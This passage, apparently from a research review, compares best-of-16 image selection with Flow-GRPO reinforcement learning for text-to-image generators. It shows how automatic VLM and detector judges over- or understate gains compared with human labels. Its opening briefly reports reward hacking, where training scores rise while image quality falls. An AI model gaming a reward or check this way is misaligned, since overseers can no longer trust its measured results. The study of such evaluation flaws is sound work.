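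Training on the checklist alone made the images worse, so a reward for matching the prompt is no safer by itself than a reward for beauty. When training used only the preference score, that score kept rising after image quality had begun to fall. Checking for known tricks brought no improvement by itself, but how the check affected the reward mattered. The win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6% when the researchers gave a bonus for avoiding the tricks instead of withholding the reward from images that used them.

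These percentages come from single training runs, and each is the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts. The human votes are more convincing. FLUX.2-dev's rating on the leaderboard rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The first round brought it to 1,190, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error. Arena also took the training prompts and votes from its own users, so the generator may have learned what that leaderboard's voters in particular prefer.

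Judges that play no part in training can reveal some reward hacking. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on the score of a text reader and tests with GenEval, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. But held-out judges can miss the same flaws, as the near-chance results on defects suggest. The paper's own authors also compare images side by side, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately, though raters with no stake in the result would be even better.

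## Best-of-16 against reinforcement learning: a benchmark gain checked by hand

Best-of-N is an alternative to reinforcement learning for getting more correct images from a generator. It draws N images for the same prompt and keeps the one that a scoring model, the picker, rates highest, without any training of the generator. In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 2,048 images per prompt and raised their generator's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96, about the score Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached with Flow-GRPO. Their picker was a small VLM that they had trained on GenEval-style prompts. They had first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both gave inconsistent ratings and strongly favoured whichever image came first.

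In November 2026, Bhatnagar compared best-of-N with Flow-GRPO and had people check the images. The study's two automatic judges ranked the two methods in opposite orders, and the human labels show what each judge got wrong.

### How selection changes a judge's errors

A judge can be fairly accurate on ordinary images and much less accurate on images that a picker has selected. Suppose 30% of a generator's images are correct, and a judge passes 90% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 images, it passes 270 correct ones and 105 wrong ones. The measured success rate is 37.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too high, and 72% of the passed images are correct.

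The error grows if the same judge also picks one passing image from 16 independent images for each prompt. The chance that none passes is 0.625¹⁶, or about 1 in 1,800, so the reported success rate is near 100%. About 72% of passing images are correct, so the true rate is near 72%, and the error rises from 7.5 points to 28. Drawing more images wouldn't help, although at least one of the 16 is correct 99.7% of the time.

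A second judge can reveal the problem if its mistakes are independent of the picker's. With the same error rates, its pass rate would be 0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 15% = 69%, close to the true 72%. If it passed 40% of the picker's mistakes instead of 15%, its pass rate would be 76%.

Best-of-16 selection overstates the success rate more when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose the generator succeeds 57% of the time on half of the prompts and 3% of the time on the rest. Overall, 30% of its images and 72% of those the judge passes are still correct. But with 16 tries, the judge passes at least one image for nearly every hard prompt too, and most of those images are wrong. The reported success rate is about 98%, while the true rate is about 52%.

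*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with FLUX.1-dev on GenEval 2. The system drew up to 16 images per prompt and released the first one that passed a check by Qwen2.5-VL. A second VLM, Qwen3-VL, then scored the errors from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.211 for all images that passed the check and 0.310 for the released ones. Hard prompts counted for more among the released images, which added 0.108 to the average error. The choice among images for the same prompt made almost no difference.

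Yin and colleagues then set the pass mark using released images instead of single candidates. This lowered the error to 0.162, but the system released an image for only 44% of the prompts, down from 57%. In a human audit, the share of released images with at least one failed or uncertain atom fell from 38% to 28%.

### The design of the comparison

Bhatnagar compared a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a trained model, its public Flow-GRPO version. The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates, but none appears in the training data. Of these, 258 combine COCO objects in harder ways, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 use everyday objects that the training reward can't detect, such as a crown or a sunflower. Across both groups, 79 prompts specify a position.

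The picker was InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM that scored each image with VQAScore's question about the whole prompt. Neither of the two judges was the picker or the training reward:

- The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about the parts of the prompt.
- The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which can look for any named object. It still checks colours with the same CLIP classifier as the training reward.

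Bhatnagar set out the main test in a written plan before generating any test images. The test compares the picker's choice among 16 images from the base model with one image from the trained model. An image counts as correct only if both judges pass it.

Three people who were not authors of the study provided 6,371 labels. They marked each statement from the prompt as true or false without knowing which model made the image. Most images in the human checks have only one label, but where two researchers labelled the same images, they agreed on 98 of 100 in the first check and 130 of 133 in the second.

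### One gap, several measurements

In the main test, a single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, best-of-16 for 58.8%, and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. Best-of-16 trailed the trained model by 9.3 points, calculated from the unrounded scores. But by the detector judge alone, the trained model led by 9.6 points, while by the VLM judge alone, best-of-16 led by 2.0 points, which could be chance.

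Bhatnagar then had people check one picked image from the base model and one image from the trained model for each prompt. They judged 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the trained model's images correct, a lead of 5.5 points for the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3). A second check, planned before its images were drawn, found a lead of 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1). It usefully confirms the first result but isn't independent of it, because both checks used the same prompts and 140 of the 398 picked images were the same.

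The table gives the trained model's lead in points on the images that people labelled. A negative number means best-of-16 was ahead. The last two columns show the percentage of correct and wrong images that each judge passed in the first check. The number before the slash is for images picked from the base model, and the number after it is for images from the trained model. Bhatnagar added the last two judges after the main analysis.

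| Judge | Lead, first check | Lead, second check | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Both judges must pass | 10.1 | 10.1 | 77.9 / 87.4 | 11.0 / 7.3 |
| Detector judge | 10.8 | 10.3 | 78.9 / 89.7 | 13.6 / 9.4 |
| VLM judge | −0.5 | −3.5 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 3.8 | 0.8 | 86.4 / 92.1 | 32.2 / 17.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 90.7 / 94.4 | 33.1 / 14.6 |

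In the first check, the detector judge reported about twice the lead that people found, and the VLM judge reported none.

### Correct images that the detector judge rejects

The detector judge rejected 21% of the correct images picked by best-of-16 but only 10% of the correct images from the trained model. These false fails lowered best-of-16's score by 14.9 points and the trained model's by 7.8. False passes raised the scores by only 4.0 and 2.3 points, respectively, so the judge's errors widened the trained model's lead from 5.5 points to 10.8.

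The two judges together reject correct images from the base model more often than correct images from the trained model, whether or not a picker chose them, so selection doesn't explain this error. On 80 prompts that one person had labelled earlier, the judges passed 78% of correct base images drawn at random, 83% of correct picked images and 90% of correct trained images.

Most of the difference comes from prompts that mention a colour. On these, the detector judge passed 60.7% of correct picked images and 81.8% of correct trained images in the first check. On the other prompts, the difference was only 4.8 points. The shared CLIP classifier could be the cause, since training rewarded colours that CLIP could identify. When Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a similar model trained elsewhere, the difference on colour prompts shrank from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1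 to 12.6 in the second. The trained model may have learned to produce colours that are easy for this kind of check, whichever classifier performs it.

The reward used in training was even more uneven. On the 258 prompts with COCO objects, it passed 61.8% of the correct images picked by best-of-16 and 85.6% of the correct images from the trained model. The trained model's lead was 16.7 points by this reward but 5.8 by human judgment, so a developer who used the reward to compare the two methods would greatly overestimate the benefit of training.

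The direction of the detector judge's error is more certain than its size. The judge overstated the lead by 5.3 points in the first check and 3.8 in the second, though the second figure could be due to chance.

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in image correction. It used GenEval's verdicts to train a VLM that writes instructions for an image editor. This raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images from 42.2 to 59.4, but the gain appeared smaller in a small human evaluation.

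### Mistakes that the picker and the VLM judge share

The VLM judge passed correct images from both models at similar rates, but it passed incorrect images picked by best-of-16 almost twice as often as incorrect images from the trained model. These false passes added 10.3 points to best-of-16's score and 4.5 to the trained model's, and the difference was enough to hide the trained model's entire lead. The gap was even wider in the second check, where the judge passed 40.9% of the incorrect best-of-16 images and 6.7% of the incorrect images from the trained model.

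Bhatnagar attributes this to how the images were selected. The picker preferred each of these images to 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to have mistakes that a VLM overlooks. Similarity between the picker and the judge can't be the main reason, although both contain a Qwen3 language model. Koyama and colleagues found that VLMs can favour captions from related models, presumably because the models share components and training data, but Idefics3-8B, which uses a Llama language model, also passed 32.2% of the wrong picked images. A Qwen judge four times as large passed about as many, so using a larger judge didn't fix the problem.

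The mix of prompts is another possible explanation. In Bhatnagar's results by prompt type, position prompts account for 40 of the 118 wrong picked images but only 11 of the 96 wrong trained images. On these prompts, the trained model led by 36.7 points when people judged the images, but by only 6.3 when the VLM judge did. If the VLM judge passed about 95% of the correct images there, as it did overall, it must have passed more than half of the wrong picked ones. A judge that is lenient about positions would hide much of the trained model's lead even if the picker didn't tend to choose misleading images. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often the judge passes wrong base images drawn at random for the same prompts.

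Judges can also understate the gap between generators when no picker selects the images. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on prompts that ask for a specific number of objects or parts. In every setup, the difference between Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev was 7.5 to 25 points smaller than in human judgments. All four setups tested with a third generator, Z-Image, reversed its human ranking against FLUX.2-dev.

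### Where training really helps

The average lead combines two very different results. The table shows the trained model's lead in points, as judged by people, for each way of choosing a base image:

| Who picked the base image | All prompts | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B VLM from 16, first check | 5.5 | −2.2 | 36.7 |
| 8B VLM from 16, second check | 6.5 | −1.6 | 39.2 |
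| 38B VLM from 16 | 2.3 | −5.6 | 34.2 |
| Both automatic judges from 8 | 9.3 | −0.3 | 48.1 |
| A person from 8 | 0.0 | −10.0 | 40.5 |

In the last row, a person looked through up to eight images from the base model for a correct one. On position prompts, the person found one 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. No way of choosing among the eight images can close that gap, because for about half of these prompts none of them is correct. On prompts that didn't test position, three images from the base model matched one from the trained model, with at least one of the three correct for 76.2% of prompts, against 75.9% for the single image.

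This method somewhat favours the base model, because the person has up to eight chances to accept a wrong image by mistake. This bias makes the tie on other prompts less certain, but it can't explain the trained model's large lead on position prompts. The labellers also finished most of this part after the planned deadline.

The result reversed for prompts with two counted objects, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". People accepted 36.7% of the picked images and only 18.3% of those from the trained model. Flow-GRPO's training prompts give a count for only one kind of object, which may explain the reversal, though Bhatnagar didn't test this.

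Training also let the model solve some prompts that the base model almost never gets right. With up to 128 images per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and failed on 3 that the base model solved. Thirteen of the 20 specify a position. With 1,024 images per prompt, the base model solved half of the 20.

### How good the picker has to be

On prompts that don't specify a position, best-of-16 is limited mainly by how well the picker chooses among the images. Across all prompts, the two judges found at least one correct image among 16 from the base model 75.6% of the time, but the VLM picker chose a correct one only 58.8% of the time. CLIPScore and PickScore reached only 47.2% and 46.5% as pickers, not far above the 41.2% for a single image. On prompts with COCO objects, even the GenEval reward was a slightly worse picker than the VLM.

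A larger picker may help. In the second check, people accepted 75.4% of the images chosen by the 38B picker and 71.1% of those chosen by the 8B version. But when Bhatnagar averaged over all possible sets of 16 images, the larger picker's lead in the automatic judges' scores was less than one point, so part of the difference may be luck.

Small VLMs can be nearly useless for choosing among generated images. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested them on 300 prompts about particular cultures. A model with 4 billion parameters barely beat random choice and did worse than CLIP. It picked the first image shown in 49% of cases, compared with 28% by chance. A model with 8 billion parameters showed almost no bias toward the first image and did better than CLIP.

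Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, avoided the need for a separate picker by letting the evaluation judge choose the best image. They gave the base model and the Flow-GRPO model equal numbers of tries on GenEval 2:

| Images per prompt | Base model | Flow-GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 23.5 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| 32 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| 128 | 68.5 | 66.6 |

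Wang and Ying conclude that training improves typical images but can make the rare best ones worse. That may be true, but the same VLM picked and scored the images, so its mistakes also raise the highest of 128 scores. Without human labels, it is hard to tell whether the small reversal at 128 images is real. In Bhatnagar's study, the trained model was still 11.8 points ahead when the judges picked from 32 tries by each model. However, its test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, unlike GenEval 2's.

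### How far the result extends

The human labels cover only one pair of models. Bhatnagar repeated the main test with FLUX.1-dev and a version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, and the automatic judges disagreed in the same way. The trained version led best-of-16 by 8.1 points when both judges had to pass an image, but trailed it by 0.3 points with the VLM judge alone. No one has labelled the images from this second pair, so the true gap is unknown.

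The prompts may favour the trained model, because it was trained on the same short templates. The average lead also depends on the share of prompts that specify a position, which is about 20% here and 18% in GenEval but could be very different in a collection of users' own prompts.

Bhatnagar is the study's only author, and two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks. The plan for the main test is in a private repository, and Bhatnagar added the first human check only after the two judges disagreed. The second check had its own plan, which makes it less likely that the human result depends on choices made after seeing the data.

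The labels also measure only whether an image matches its prompt. Training made the images for a prompt more alike. By one measure, 32 images from the trained model had the variety of 3.1 clearly different images, compared with 4.3 for the base model. Best-of-16 keeps more variety but needs about 16 times as much computation per prompt. If training takes roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, as Flow-GRPO's developers report, the trained model needs less total computation than best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts.
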